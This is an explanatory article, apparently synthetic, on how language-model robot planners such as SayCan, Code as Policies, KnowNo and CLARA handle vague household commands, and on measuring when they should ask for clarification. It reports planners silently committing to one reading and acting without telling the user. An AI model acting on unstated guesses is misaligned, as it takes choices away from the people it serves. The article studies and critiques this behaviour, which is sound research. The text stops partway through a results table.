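# Silent guessing by language-model robot planners given underspecified household commands

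## What a vague command leaves open and how a planner acts on it

A language-model robot planner is a language model that turns a person's command and a description of the scene into steps or code for a robot. People give such robots the commands they would give each other, and those commands leave things out. In silent guessing, the planner picks one of the things the person could have meant, and the robot acts on it without asking or stating what was assumed.

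Much of this guessing is welcome, since hardly anyone wants a robot that asks how many centimetres "a bit to the left" means. Guessing becomes a problem when the user cares about the missing detail, because the robot has already moved something by the time the user finds out about the guess.

SayCan and Code as Policies, two systems that Google researchers built in 2022, set the pattern for this kind of planner. Google DeepMind's 2023 demo paper *Demonstrating Large Language Models on Robots* groups them under one structure, which takes an instruction and produces a step-by-step procedure or a program. Their language models are long out of date, but *Code as Agent Harness*, a 2026 survey, traces a continuing line of code-writing robot systems back to Code as Policies. A planner's design also determines what it can output, which strongly affects whether it can ask anything.

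### Two cups and two places

Suppose someone says "put the cup away" in a kitchen where a blue cup and a white cup stand on the counter, and where a cup might go in the cupboard or in the dishwasher. The command leaves two choices open, which cup and which place, with two options each. That makes four readings:

- the blue cup goes in the cupboard
- the blue cup goes in the dishwasher
- the white cup goes in the cupboard
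- the white cup goes in the dishwasher

A reading is one complete way of filling in what the command leaves open. "The blue cup" alone is only half of one, since a robot holding the blue cup still has to take it somewhere. The robot must also pick a grip, a route and a spot on the shelf, but the user doesn't care about those, so they add no readings. (The singular "the cup" rules out clearing away both, though a tired host may well mean exactly that.)

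A command is underspecified if, in the given scene, it leaves open at least one choice that matters to the user. Suppose a robot is told to "put the cup away" in a kitchen with a blue cup and a white cup, either of which could go in the cupboard or the dishwasher. The command has four readings. If only the blue cup is there, it has two. It also has two if both cups are there but the blue one is dirty and the white one is clean, because the dirty cup belongs in the dishwasher and the clean one in the cupboard, so choosing the cup also settles where it goes. If the only cup is a dirty one, the command has a single reading, and asking the user a question would be a nuisance.

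This holds only if the extra fact reaches the planner. A planner given only the object names "blue cup" and "white cup" gets no information about coffee stains, so all four readings remain possible.

Abugurain and Park (2024), in *Integrating Disambiguation and User Preferences into Large Language Models for Robot Motion*, call a sentence "ambiguous" only if it has several equally probable interpretations, such as "Go to the room where I forgot my keys". They consider "Go to the room I like the most" clear in meaning but incomplete, because the robot lacks a fact about the user's taste. By their definitions, the choice of cup is an ambiguity, while the place where this particular household keeps its cups is closer to a preference. The distinction is useful because a robot can store a preference and never ask about it again, as their system does, whereas "the cup" may mean a different cup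 tomorrow. But "equally probable" is a strict condition. If three people in four would mean the blue cup, the command doesn't meet it, yet a robot that picks the blue cup will still be wrong for the fourth. The wider term "underspecified" covers both of their categories, however probable each interpretation is.

### Four responses

Faced with the two cups, a planner can do four things.

- It can ask a clarification question, a question meant to settle which reading the user intends: "The blue cup or the white one?"
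- It can make a stated assumption, choosing by itself but announcing the choice before or while the robot acts: "I'm putting the blue cup in the cupboard."
- It can make a silent commitment, acting on one reading without asking and without stating the assumption.
- It can fail to produce a usable plan, through a refusal, a program that crashes, or a step the robot cannot perform.

The second and third responses are easy to confuse. If a planner says "OK, putting the cup away", the user doesn't learn which cup it chose or where it will put it, and so can't object. This is still silent commitment. So is naming the blue cup only in a log file, unless the user sees the entry in time. The fourth response can be mistaken for guessing. A planner that crashes on every vague command neither asks questions nor guesses, so a low question count alone doesn't show that a planner guesses.

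### SayCan: score every skill, take the best

In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) describe SayCan, which they built for a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen with 15 objects and 5 locations. The robot has a fixed set of skills, each with a short text label such as "pick up the sponge" or "go to the table". They write that the user's instruction "can be long, abstract, or ambiguous".

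Planning runs in rounds. In each round the language model (mainly PaLM, with 540 billion parameters) rates every label on the list for how probable it is as the next step, given the instruction and the steps so far. A second component estimates how likely each skill is to succeed from where the robot now stands. For picking things up, this estimate comes from a function that the team trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a reward for success; it is high when the object is in view and low when the robot faces an empty floor. For other skills it is cruder: putting something down always gets 1.0, and stopping gets a fixed 0.1. SayCan multiplies the two numbers and picks the skill with the largest product:

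$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; p(\ell_\pi \mid i)\; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)$$

Here Π is the list of skills, ℓ_π the label of skill π, *i* the instruction, *s* the current state of the robot and its surroundings, and c_π the event that the skill succeeds. The robot carries out the selected skill, SayCan adds the skill's label to the text, and the process repeats until SayCan selects "done".

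The numbers in this first round for the two cups are invented. The white cup stands further back on the counter, behind a kettle.

| Skill | Language model's score | Estimated chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the white cup | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| pick up the blue cup | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.315 |
| go to the cupboard | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.100 |
| done | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

The robot takes the blue cup. The language model scored the white cup slightly higher, but the kettle reversed the order by making the white cup harder to reach. How easily the gripper can reach a cup helps determine what is possible, but it is poor evidence of which cup the user meant, and multiplying the scores merges the two kinds of information into one number. In the next round, with "pick up the blue cup" now part of the text, "go to the cupboard" might beat "go to the dishwasher" by 0.45 to 0.40.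 Two rounds have then reduced four readings of the command to one without ever comparing the four as wholes.

SayCan didn't ask which cup was meant because asking wasn't one of its options. The kitchen experiments used skills for picking up, finding or going to, and putting down, plus the option to stop. SayCan picks the highest-scoring option from that list and never computes a score for a question, so even an exact tie between the cups would end in a grasp. The scores do hint that the cups were close. Ahn and colleagues display them so that people can follow the decision, and later systems apply a calibrated cut-off to such scores to decide when to ask, but the basic algorithm uses only the highest-scoring option.

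The prompt also encourages silent guessing. It contains 17 worked examples, which strongly affect the output. In a text-only simulator, SayCan produced a correct and properly terminated plan for 10% of instructions without any examples and for 88% with all 17. In one example, a person asks for "some snacks", and the model answer is to fetch a Twix and some dried fruit. That is reasonable, since "some snacks" leaves the choice to the robot. In another, a person has finished "my drink" and wants it thrown away, and the model answer is to look for a Sprite can, though nothing in the example identifies the drink as Sprite. As in the cup problem, the command leaves the object unclear, and the example shows the robot settling on one without saying so. None of the 17 examples contains a question to the user.

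A variant of SayCan has the language model write an "Explanation" line before it scores the skills. In the snack example, this line ends "I will bring jalapeno chips and an apple". If the robot said this aloud before setting off, it would adequately state its assumption to the user. In the system as described, the line is meant to improve the scoring, so the user learns of the choice only if the engineers make the text available to them.

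The original SayCan experiments don't show how often the system guessed wrong. On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, PaLM-SayCan chose a correct plan 84% of the time and carried it out 74% of the time. "Correct" meant that at least two of three human raters agreed the plan could achieve the instruction, and Ahn and colleagues point out that many instructions have several valid solutions. That test is right for "bring me a soda", but for "put the cup away" it could pass all four readings, including the three the user didn't want. Ahn and colleagues do list ambiguous references among the system's weaknesses, but their example, a request for drinks with caffeine, depends as much on knowing what is in a can as on knowing what the user has in mind.

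### Code as Policies: where "the cup" becomes one cup

In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) had the language model write a Python program instead of choosing steps from a fixed menu. The prompt starts with import lines that show which robot functions exist, followed by example commands, each written as a code comment with the matching program below it. The system adds the new command as a final comment, and the model (OpenAI's Codex) continues the text with code. An automatic check rejects programs that import modules or call a few risky Python functions, and the robot runs the rest.

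Phrases such as "the cup" usually go to a second, smaller program, also written by the language model, whose job is to turn a description into the name of an object. For the kitchen the two pieces might look like this (an illustration in the style of the paper's prompts, not code from it):

```python
objects = ['blue cup', 'white cup', 'cupboard', 'dishwasher']
# put the cup away.
cup_name = parse_obj_name('the cup', f'objects = {get_obj_names()}')
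place_name = parse_obj_name('where the cup belongs', f'objects = {get_obj_names()}')
put_first_on_second(cup_name, place_name)

# inside parse_obj_name, for 'the cup':
ret_val = 'blue cup'
```

Until the last line, "the cup" could mean either cup. That line sets it to the string 'blue cup', and the program doesn't use the white cup after that. For a phrase like "the left most block", the generated code looks up the blocks' positions and compares them, so the answer follows from the scene and anyone can check it. The code has no such way to compute which cup "the cup" means, so the name in that line is whatever Codex rates as the most probable continuation. Liang and colleagues run the model at temperature 0, which means it always emits the top-rated next piece of text, so the output doesn't show the runner-up.

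A Python program could do better by collecting every object that fits "the cup", counting them, and doing something else if there were two. The same helper already returns a list of both bowls when the phrase is "the bowls".

In Code as Policies, the function lists for the tabletop and kitchen robots include `say(message)`, which voices a message through a speaker, but no function that waits for an answer and returns it to the program. Code as Policies therefore differs slightly from SayCan, because its programs can ask a question aloud but can't receive the answer while they run. Liang and colleagues can keep a session going by adding each command and its program to the prompt, so a program could voice "Which cup?", stop, and receive the answer as the next command. The model would have to come up with this approach without being told to.

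The worked examples don't suggest asking the user a question either. The file *tabletop_ui.py* on Hugging Face, a code-sharing site, is a user's copy of the tabletop prompt (first author Jacky Liang's demo folder on the site, *code-as-policies*, lists a file of the same name). In one example, the command is to hide the blue bowl, and two other bowls could cover it. The program picks one at random, announces which, and then moves it. The program has stated its assumption, but the user can object only while the announcement lasts. When the command is to cut the bowls in half, the program answers that it can only move objects around. In another example, the command is to put something between the blue bowl and the green block, and the program agrees and proceeds even though the scene's object list contains neither. Across the whole file, the robot makes announcements, refuses commands and answers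 questions, but never asks any.

The published demonstrations mostly avoided the problem. The tabletop prompt supported only sets of unique objects because the vision system couldn't keep track of duplicates, which ruled out two identical cups. In the kitchen, the user told the robot to put away a coke can and an apple only after showing it the compost, recycling and landfill bins and telling it where the two items were. Course slides from UT Austin (2023) reproduce the resulting program. Before driving off, the robot announces that it is putting the can and the apple in "their corresponding bins", which repeats the command without naming a bin. This could do little harm because the three bins had already been identified, but a similar announcement about two unidentified cups would not tell the user which cup the robot had chosen.

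The blog post *Robots That Write Their Own Code* (2022), by Liang and Zeng, presents filling gaps as a selling point. It describes turning a word like "faster" into an exact speed as common sense, which is reasonable for speeds. The post also states that the method assumes every instruction is feasible, that nobody can tell in advance whether the generated code will be useful, and that programs no person has checked may cause unintended behaviour. The automatic check looks only for dangerous Python, so it wouldn't catch a program that moves the wrong cup. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code-generating systems, identifies the central bottleneck of such robots as physical grounding, the step from discrete code to continuous motion. That is a real problem, but better perception and motor control would do little to stop a robot from putting the wrong cup away.

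### Unable to ask, or failing to notice

When a planner acts on "put the cup away" without asking a question, there are at least two possible explanations. The system may have offered no way to ask, or it may have offered one and the model failed to recognize that the command had more than one reading. An observer would see the same behavior in both cases, but they need different repairs. An engineer can fix the first in an afternoon by adding a function for asking questions, while the second is a property of the model.

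SayCan makes the difference easy to see because adding a skill to it is simple. Ahn and colleagues later added drawer skills by putting new labels on the list, supplying success estimates and writing a few prompt examples. The system then planned all 21 test queries about drawers correctly, though the arm carried out only a third of them. Suppose someone likewise adds "ask which cup", with a success estimate of 1.0 because a robot can nearly always speak. If the language model gives that label 0.03 in the invented example, the product is 0.03 and the blue cup still scores highest at 0.315, but the robot's silence is now evidence about the model. If the language model gives it 0.40, the robot asks. But if the engineer had given asking a fixed estimate of 0.1, as SayCan does for stopping, the same 0.40 would shrink to 0.04, and the interface would make the robot reach for the blue cup even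 though the model had scored asking higher.

Inner Monologue, a follow-up to SayCan, updates the plan using human feedback and reports on whether each step worked. Human feedback is only a partial remedy, because a planner that can receive answers still needs some reason to ask for them.

Experimenters can also test whether a model notices ambiguity without having it control a robot or ask a question. Abugurain and Park gave several models 40 navigation commands, half of them ambiguous, to sort into ambiguous and clear. GPT-4 got 69% right without examples, where random guessing would get 50%, and 79% with a few examples. Their own trained classifier scored 85%, but that probably overstates its accuracy. Of the 155 ambiguous commands in their collection, 135 were GPT-4's rewordings of the other 20, and they chose the test sentences only after duplicating the rarer class, so the training data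 may well have included near-copies of test sentences. GPT-4's result without examples doesn't have that problem, though 40 sentences is a small test and the model dates from 2023. It does suggest that a planner of that generation would have missed some ambiguous commands even if it had a good way to ask about them.

A model that notices an ambiguity may still not ask about it. It can recognize that the command could mean either cup, judge the blue one far more likely, and act on that judgment, sometimes sensibly. An experiment can therefore attribute a silent guess to the model only if the model had a working way to ask and the prompt mentioned it. A planner that can output only grasps and movements will ask no questions, whether or not it notices the ambiguity.

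Developers still write the menu of actions by hand. Google's *Task orchestration* guide for its robotics models describes a loop in which the model requests a function and the software runs it and returns the result, until the model stops calling functions or reaches a step limit. The example functions are `move` and `setGripperState`. A model in such a loop could presumably stop and write a question as ordinary text, which gives it more room to ask than SayCan had, but whether anyone reads the question and replies depends on the developer. The example task mentions one blue block and one orange bowl, so the model doesn't need to ask which objects are meant.

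## How several plausible readings become one action

In SayCan, the robot always carries out the top-scoring option and has no chance to ask for clarification. If the blue cup scores highest, the robot reaches for it in the same way whether the cup leads by 0.90 or by 0.01.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, measured the downsides of this guessing. Their system, KnowNo, also starts from a language model's scores, but before the robot moves, it checks how many options are still plausible and asks the user unless exactly one is left. The group, from Princeton and Google DeepMind, mainly used Google's PaLM-2L, a 2023 model, so their success rates are not a guide to current planners. But a 2026 survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, still presents KnowNo as a statistical rule for deciding when a robot should seek help.

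### Two bowls and a microwave

In the paper's opening example, a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on a kitchen counter, and the user says "Place the bowl in the microwave, please." The language model proposes four next steps and scores them.

| Next step | Score | At or above the cut-off of 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.44 | yes |
| put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.41 | yes |
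| put the plastic bowl in the recycling bin | 0.08 | no |
| put the metal bowl in the landfill bin | 0.03 | no |

Under single-best execution, the robot puts the plastic bowl in without telling the user that the metal one scored 0.03 lower. KnowNo instead keeps every option that reaches the cut-off, and these form the prediction set. If the set holds one option, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks for help. Here two options remain, so the robot asks, "Which one, plastic or metal?" and the user picks plastic.

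Suppose the scores were true probabilities, so that of 100 users who gave this command in this kitchen, 44 meant the plastic bowl, 41 meant the metal bowl, and 15 meant something else. A robot that acted on the top option would be wrong for 56 of them. If it first asked "plastic or metal?", it would be right for 85.

Language models' scores are rarely that trustworthy, and Ren and colleagues treat them as uncalibrated. This example gives a reason to doubt them, because metal in a microwave can start a fire and most people would take the plastic bowl without asking. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024), a follow-up from Princeton, lists the choice between a metal and a plastic bowl for the microwave among the commands that become clear once safety is considered. On that view, the score of 0.41 reflects the model's weakness on microwave safety more than anything the user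 left open. The robot's question was still worth asking, given how the model had scored the metal bowl. If the choice were between two equally harmless cups, the same scores would reflect real ambiguity.

### Turning a plan into one letter

Comparing whole plans by their probability is harder than it looks. A language model builds a sentence from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of the sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

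$$p(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(\sigma_i \mid \sigma_1, \ldots, \sigma_{i-1})$$

Here *y* is the plan, σ_i its *i*-th token and *k* the number of tokens. Each extra token multiplies the score by another number below 1, so long plans tend to score low just for being long. A plan may also score low only because there are many ways to phrase it. Opening a drawer and putting a sponge inside is one act, but a model can word it in several ways, which split its probability between them.

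KnowNo gets round both problems by turning planning into a multiple-choice question:

1. A prompt with worked examples from other scenes leads the model to write four possible next steps that differ in meaning.
2. KnowNo adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order.
3. A second prompt gives the scene, the command and the five options, lettered A to E, and asks which is correct, with a single letter as the answer.
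4. KnowNo reads off the probability that the model gives to each letter.

All five answers are now one token long. In one of the paper's examples, a Coke, a bottled tea and a Pepsi stand on a counter with two drawers, and the command is to put the Coke in "the drawer". The options list the top drawer and the bottom drawer under separate letters, so the model compares both readings at once. If the model fails to list what the user meant, the user can pick the fifth option and name the right action.

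Ren and colleagues tested how much the letters matter, using a simulated robot arm with three blocks and three bowls. They wrote commands with three kinds of vagueness:

- attribute, such as calling a bowl a "receptacle"
- spatial, such as "next to" when the user has a particular side in mind
- numeric, such as "a few blocks" for two or three

When KnowNo scored the letters labelling the options, it asked for help on 18% of the attribute commands, 69% of the spatial ones and 79% of the numeric ones. When it scored whole sentences by raw probability instead, those rates rose to 32%, 82% and 100%. The numeric options varied most in length, and with sentence scores the robot presented about four options every time. The target success rate was 85% in both cases and the commands were no vaguer, so most of the extra questions came from a worse measure of the model's confidence.

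### Where the cut-off comes from

KnowNo sets the cut-off of 0.21 using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into sets of answers with a known chance of containing the right one. An engineer who picked the cut-off by intuition would not know how often the robot would go wrong. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the general method, which takes only a few lines of code.

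It starts with a calibration set: *N* practice cases, each with a scene, a command, the lettered options and the option the user really meant. For each case, KnowNo computes how badly the model underrated the true option:

$$\kappa_i = 1 - \hat{f}(x_i)_{y_i}$$

The term $\hat{f}(x_i)_{y_i}$ is the model's score for the true option $y_i$ in case $x_i$. If the model gave the right answer 0.90, κ is 0.10, and if it gave the right answer 0.05, κ is 0.95. The user chooses an acceptable error rate ε. The threshold is then a quantile of these values, that is, the value at a certain place when they stand in order from smallest to largest:

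$$\hat{q} = \text{the } \frac{\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil}{N} \text{ quantile of } \kappa_1, \ldots, \kappa_N$$

The half-brackets mean rounding up. For a new command, the prediction set holds every option *y* with

$$\hat{f}(x_{\text{new}})_y \ge 1 - \hat{q}$$

Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration cases and, in the kitchen trials, aimed for an error rate of at most 15%. Since (400 + 1) × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341, $\hat{q}$ is the 341st smallest of the 400 values. If that value is 0.79, the cut-off is 1 − 0.79 = 0.21, as in the microwave example, and the model gave the true option a score of at least 0.21 in at least 341 of the 400 calibration cases.

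The recipe works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its κ is equally likely to have any of the 401 ranks among the 401 values. The chance that it is among the lowest 341 is 341/401, or 85.04%, and in all those cases the true option clears the cut-off. This is true however good or bad the model is. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random scores give valid sets, but those sets have to be so large that they are useless. A robot with a very poor language model would still meet its target, but it would have to ask about nearly everything.

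KnowNo is a little stricter than this. The 85% is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected, but an engineer has only one, which may be unlucky. So Ren and colleagues lower the working error rate until they can be 99% sure that their 400 cases give at least 85% success. Here the working error rate is about 11%, which moves $\hat{q}$ from the 341st value to the 357th. This lowers the cut-off, so the robot asks somewhat more often than under the plain formula.

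Jobs with several steps need one more idea. The robot's first move changes what it sees next, so the steps of one job are not independent cases. KnowNo therefore treats the whole job as a single case and gives it the lowest score that any of its true steps received:

$$\hat{f}(\bar{x})_{\bar{y}} = \min_{t} \hat{f}(x^t)_{y^t}$$

KnowNo gives a multi-step job the lowest score among its correct actions, so a job whose correct actions scored 0.70, 0.55 and 0.25 scores 0.25. It calibrates a cut-off on these minimum scores and applies it at every step. If the lowest score meets the cut-off, so do all the others, so the success rate holds for the complete job.

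Ren and colleagues also cite a proof that this kind of set is the smallest possible on average, provided the model's scores are true probabilities. But minimizing the average size doesn't necessarily minimize interruptions. Two commands with sets of one and three options lead to one question, while two commands with two options each lead to two, even though the average size is the same. Ren and colleagues leave reducing interruptions to future work.

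### What the guarantee assumes

For a user who accepts 15% errors, KnowNo promises at least 85% completed tasks, under four conditions:

- New commands come from the same mix of scenes, wordings and intentions as the calibration set.
- The user answers questions truthfully and picks the right option.
- The text description given to the model contains the relevant objects.
- The arm can carry out whichever step the system settles on.

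The first condition is the hardest to meet in a home. If someone buys a dishwasher, or a guest who calls every cup a "mug" comes to stay, the 400 old cases no longer represent the new ones. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the cases carries no information, is also less plausible in sequential settings. KnowNo handles dependence between steps by treating each job as a whole, but the next job must still resemble the calibration jobs.

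The guarantee is also an average over commands, so the robot can do much worse on vague commands than on clear ones. Suppose half of a household's commands are clear and the robot gets 99% of them right. It can then get only 71% of the vague half right and still reach 85% overall, and the overall rate won't show the difference. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the simple score KnowNo uses tends to fall short of the target on hard groups of cases and exceed it on easy ones.

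A calibrated planner can still guess silently. In one kitchen scene, with a Sprite, a bag of chips and a Coke on the counter, the command was "Put the soda in the drawer." With two sodas and two drawers, the command had four readings. KnowNo's prediction set held only one of them, the Coke in the top drawer, so the planner didn't ask the user which was meant. The user happened to mean that one, and the case counted as a success. Ren and colleagues single it out as a sign of the model's bias towards the top drawer over the middle one. If the user had wanted the middle drawer, the robot would have put the Coke in the wrong place without asking.

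### The cost of never asking

The comparison most relevant to silent guessing is between KnowNo and "No Help", the paper's name for a version that always executes the top option. Ren and colleagues made this comparison on two kinds of physical robot.

In the kitchen trials, a mobile robot stood at an office counter with three objects on it and picked one up, put it in a drawer or threw it into one of three bins. In the sorting trials, a fixed arm put three toy foods on a blue or a green plate according to what a simulated person liked. KnowNo was also compared with Simple Set, a simpler way of asking that adds options, highest score first, until their combined score passes a chosen total. In the microwave example, a total of 0.90 would include the recycling bin as a third option, because the scores of the two bowls add up to only 0.85. To make the comparison fair, Simple Set was tuned until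 its plans were right as often as KnowNo's.

| Trials | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | No Help | 62% | 51% | never |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Sorting | No Help | 41% | 38% | never |
| Sorting | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% of trials, 58% of steps |
| Sorting | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | all trials, 72% of steps |

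Task success was 25 percentage points lower in the kitchen and 36 points lower in the sorting job when the robot never asked for clarification. In the kitchen, most of the gap between correct plans and completed tasks comes from the arm, whose movements succeeded about 86% of the time. Clarification questions don't prevent those failures. The gap nearly disappears in the sorting trials because the arm failed only once in KnowNo's 50 runs.

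We would expect a lower score for sorting because each job requires several guesses, and any of them can be wrong. If the three foods meant three independent decisions, a planner that got each one right 74% of the time would finish only about 41% of the jobs without a mistake.

In the kitchen, KnowNo interrupted the user 67 times per 100 commands to get 25 more plans right, or nearly three questions for each additional correct plan. It still got 13% of the plans wrong. Some of those failures would be silent guesses, where the set held only one option and that option was wrong. In others, the robot asked but didn't offer the right answer, and the person then had to stop the robot under the experiment's rules, which is a much milder failure than putting a bowl in the wrong place.

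Three other baselines appeared in the simulated tests, with 200 runs for each kind of vagueness:

- Ensemble Set asked the model 20 times with different worked examples in the prompt and counted the votes for each option. It did well at some settings, at 20 times the computing cost. In some scenes, though, all 20 runs missed the right option. Getting the same answer repeatedly is therefore poor evidence that a command was clear.
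- Prompt Set told the model to write down every option that might be correct. It did worst overall, and on the spatial commands it reached only 35% success.
- Binary had the model name one action and then label itself "Certain" or "Uncertain". It worked well at some success levels, but the user couldn't adjust it and got no list of options to choose from.

Binary may have looked weaker than it had to as a baseline, because its prompt teaches the model to be certain about a wrong plan. In one of the two published examples from the prompt, the command names a "cyan receptacle", which is a bowl according to the paper's word list, but the plan labeled "Certain" has the robot put a yellow block in front of a blue block.

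Against the 85% target, KnowNo came closest overall. The baselines drifted further from it as the commands became vaguer.

### Three language models, one target

Ren and colleagues repeated the kitchen planning on two other language models, without the physical robot, and kept the target at 85%. One was a version of PaLM-2L with instruction tuning, which is further training on example instructions and good responses to them. The other was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003).

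| Model | Right plan | Average options in the set | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2L | 87% | 2.22 | 67% |
| PaLM-2L, instruction-tuned | 86% | 1.86 | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87% | 2.50 | 86% |

Instruction tuning did not change the help rate, so a user would have been interrupted just as often. It did make the questions shorter, mostly by reducing the number of sets with three or four options. The user would have heard "the Coke or the Pepsi?" more often and a long list of options less often.

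GPT-3.5 favoured options labelled D or E and avoided those labelled A or B, though the letters carry no information about what the user wants. If "the blue cup" was labelled D and "the white cup" A, the label raised the blue cup's score. Under single-best execution, the robot would therefore have chosen some options because of their letters. KnowNo made up for the poor scores by asking for clarification on 86% of the commands, and it still met the target.

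All three success rates are nearly equal because KnowNo keeps them at that level. The models differ in the number and length of the questions they lead to. The language model in KnowNo only scores letters, and a fixed rule outside it determines when the robot asks, so the 67% figure doesn't measure PaLM-2L's own inclination to ask. If the user accepts more errors, the same scores lead to fewer questions. The "No Help" figures show the consequences of guessing, but not how often a planner would guess if it could ask. Measuring that requires a different experiment, and a later study that reran KnowNo on other commands comes closer to one.

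Ren and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3, training it further on their own examples, so that it would judge its certainty better. Even with thousands of examples, it overfitted, learning them without getting better at new cases. *CoFineLLM* (2025) returns to fine-tuning with a method that builds in conformal prediction from the start. Its premise is that robots can ask for help too often to be practical when engineers calibrate a model only after training it.

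### Why these are not error rates for ordinary homes

Ren and colleagues chose how many commands in the kitchen trials would be vague and in what way, so we can't conclude from the trials that a silent planner of 2023 misread 38% of household commands.

The kitchen commands were divided equally among seven types. Two were clear, such as "Bring me a Coke". Two left a choice that the user didn't care about, such as "Bring me a cola" when either Coke or Pepsi would do. The other three were harder. One didn't specify a location, such as "Put the Coke in the drawer" when there were two drawers. Another involved a possible danger, such as putting a bowl on the stove. The last used a pronoun that only common sense could resolve, such as "it is rotten" when the options were an apple and a bottle of water. All seven types surely occur in real kitchens, but there is no reason to think they occur equally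 often.

For the drawer commands, Ren and colleagues picked the intended drawer at random, so even a perfect planner that never asked could get only half of them right. In the simulated spatial tests, the intended side of "next to" was one of four, also picked at random, which caps a silent planner at 25%. People at home are more predictable. If someone always keeps the Coke in the top drawer, a robot could learn that habit and guess right far more often than in the experiment.

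The sorting trials went further by hiding facts that the planner needed. The simulated person had opinions on 28 toy foods, but the prompt revealed only ten of them. The person liked corn, celery and pears, and disliked pretzels, crackers and mustard. The model had to infer from this where to put a chicken drumstick or a piece of cheese, both of which belonged with the donuts on the plate for disliked food. The 41% for silent sorting therefore reflects both poor reasoning from known tastes and missing information that no reasoning could supply. A third set of trials, with a two-armed robot, used only ambiguous commands, and KnowNo asked for help on 92% of them.

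The design inflates the number of questions less than one might think. If the kitchen trials followed the planned mix, four commands in seven needed no question, so at most 43% did, but KnowNo asked on 67%. More than a third of its questions therefore probably went to users who had been clear or who would have been happy with any of the options. The help rate alone doesn't show this. Liang, Zhang and Fisac also criticize the measure, because a low help rate isn't a virtue when the commands are ambiguous, and a question can include an irrelevant option, as when a robot sent for a soda offers Coke, Sprite and an apple. They instead propose an "overask rate", the share of clear tasks on which the robot is uncertain, and an "overstep rate", the share of the robot's confident decisions that are wrong.

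The overstep rate roughly measures how often silent guesses go wrong, but it leaves out guesses that happen to be right. Putting the Coke in the top drawer would not have counted as an overstep, even though the user didn't choose where it went.

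## What decides which reading the planner picks

KnowNo reads the model's score for every option, so it can show that the metal bowl scored nearly as high as the plastic one. Many planners output only a plan, which doesn't reveal a close runner-up. An engineer can look for one by changing parts of the prompt that don't affect what the user wants, then requesting the plan again. If the new plan uses a different cup, the choice of cup depended on something irrelevant.

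Park, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *CLARA*, built a robot system around this check.

### Fifteen plans for one command

CLARA generates 15 plans for the same command. For each plan, it draws a random handful of worked examples from a larger pool and shuffles the list of objects in the scene. The wording of the command stays the same, always preceded by the phrase "considering the ambiguity of the goal".

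The paper illustrates the method with three plans for the command "pick a block" in a scene with a red, a yellow and a blue block. In the pool's four examples, the robot picks a red block, a block coloured like a banana, something that resembles a tree, and something that is not blue.

| Examples in the prompt | Order of the object list | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| red, tree, not blue | red, yellow, blue | pick the yellow block |
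| banana, not blue | red, yellow, blue | pick the red block |
| tree, banana | blue, yellow, red | pick the blue block |

Each plan is a valid robot command that doesn't indicate any uncertainty, so a user who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that the other two were possible. The yellow and red plans came from the same object order, so only the examples can explain why they differ. This is a toy illustration and doesn't measure any model's behavior.

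To turn the disagreement into a number, CLARA keeps only the part of each plan that can vary, here the name of the block. It converts each name into a word embedding, a list of numbers that places words with similar uses close together, and measures the distance between every two names. Yellow and red are 2.5 apart, yellow and blue 1.7, red and blue 2.3. The uncertainty score is the average, (2.5 + 1.7 + 2.3) / 3 ≈ 2.17, which the paper prints as 2.1. If all three plans had named the same block, it would be 0. In simplified form:

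$$\sigma = \frac{2}{H(H-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(y_i, y_j)$$

Here *H* is the number of plans, $y_i$ the name in the *i*-th plan, and *d* the distance between two names. The fraction divides by the number of pairs. If a plan has several blanks to fill, such as an object and the person who gets it, CLARA computes σ for each blank and averages the results.

The score gives more weight to confusing yellow with red than to confusing yellow with blue, though both mistakes are equally bad for a user who wanted the yellow block. It also depends on the number of candidates. Fifteen plans make 105 pairs. If the model splits as evenly as it can between two blocks, eight to seven, 56 of those pairs disagree, while an even split among three blocks gives 75. An even split between two cups therefore looks more certain than one among three. If every plan also sends the cup to the same cupboard, averaging over the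 two blanks halves the score.

Park and colleagues set CLARA's threshold at the 80th percentile of scores for a set of commands known to be clear, so about a fifth of clear commands will score above it by design. When a command scores above the threshold, CLARA prompts the language model to judge whether the robot is able to do the task. If it is, CLARA labels the command ambiguous and the model writes a clarification question. Otherwise, the command is labeled infeasible.

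### Clear, ambiguous or infeasible

Park and colleagues tested this on SaGC, a dataset they made with 15 scenes and three types of robot, for cooking, cleaning and massage. They wrote 105 commands by hand, had GPT-3.5 expand them to about 5,200, and had four people check the labels. The dataset has 1,749 clear, 1,560 ambiguous and 1,917 infeasible commands. The right label depends on the robot. In a room with coffee, a coffee machine, water and bread, "he looks tired, can you help him?" is clear for a cooking robot, which should make coffee. The command is infeasible for a cleaning robot, and a massage robot may need to ask for more information.

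The dataset's "ambiguous" label covers more than underspecified commands. Under their guidelines, checkers applied it if several answers would be acceptable or if the command contained a word like "any", so it also covers commands that leave the choice to the robot.

The detection score (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen unclear command, meaning an ambiguous or infeasible one, gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen clear command. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Three-way accuracy is the share of commands that the whole system classifies correctly.

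| Measure | LLaMA 7B | GPT-3.5 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
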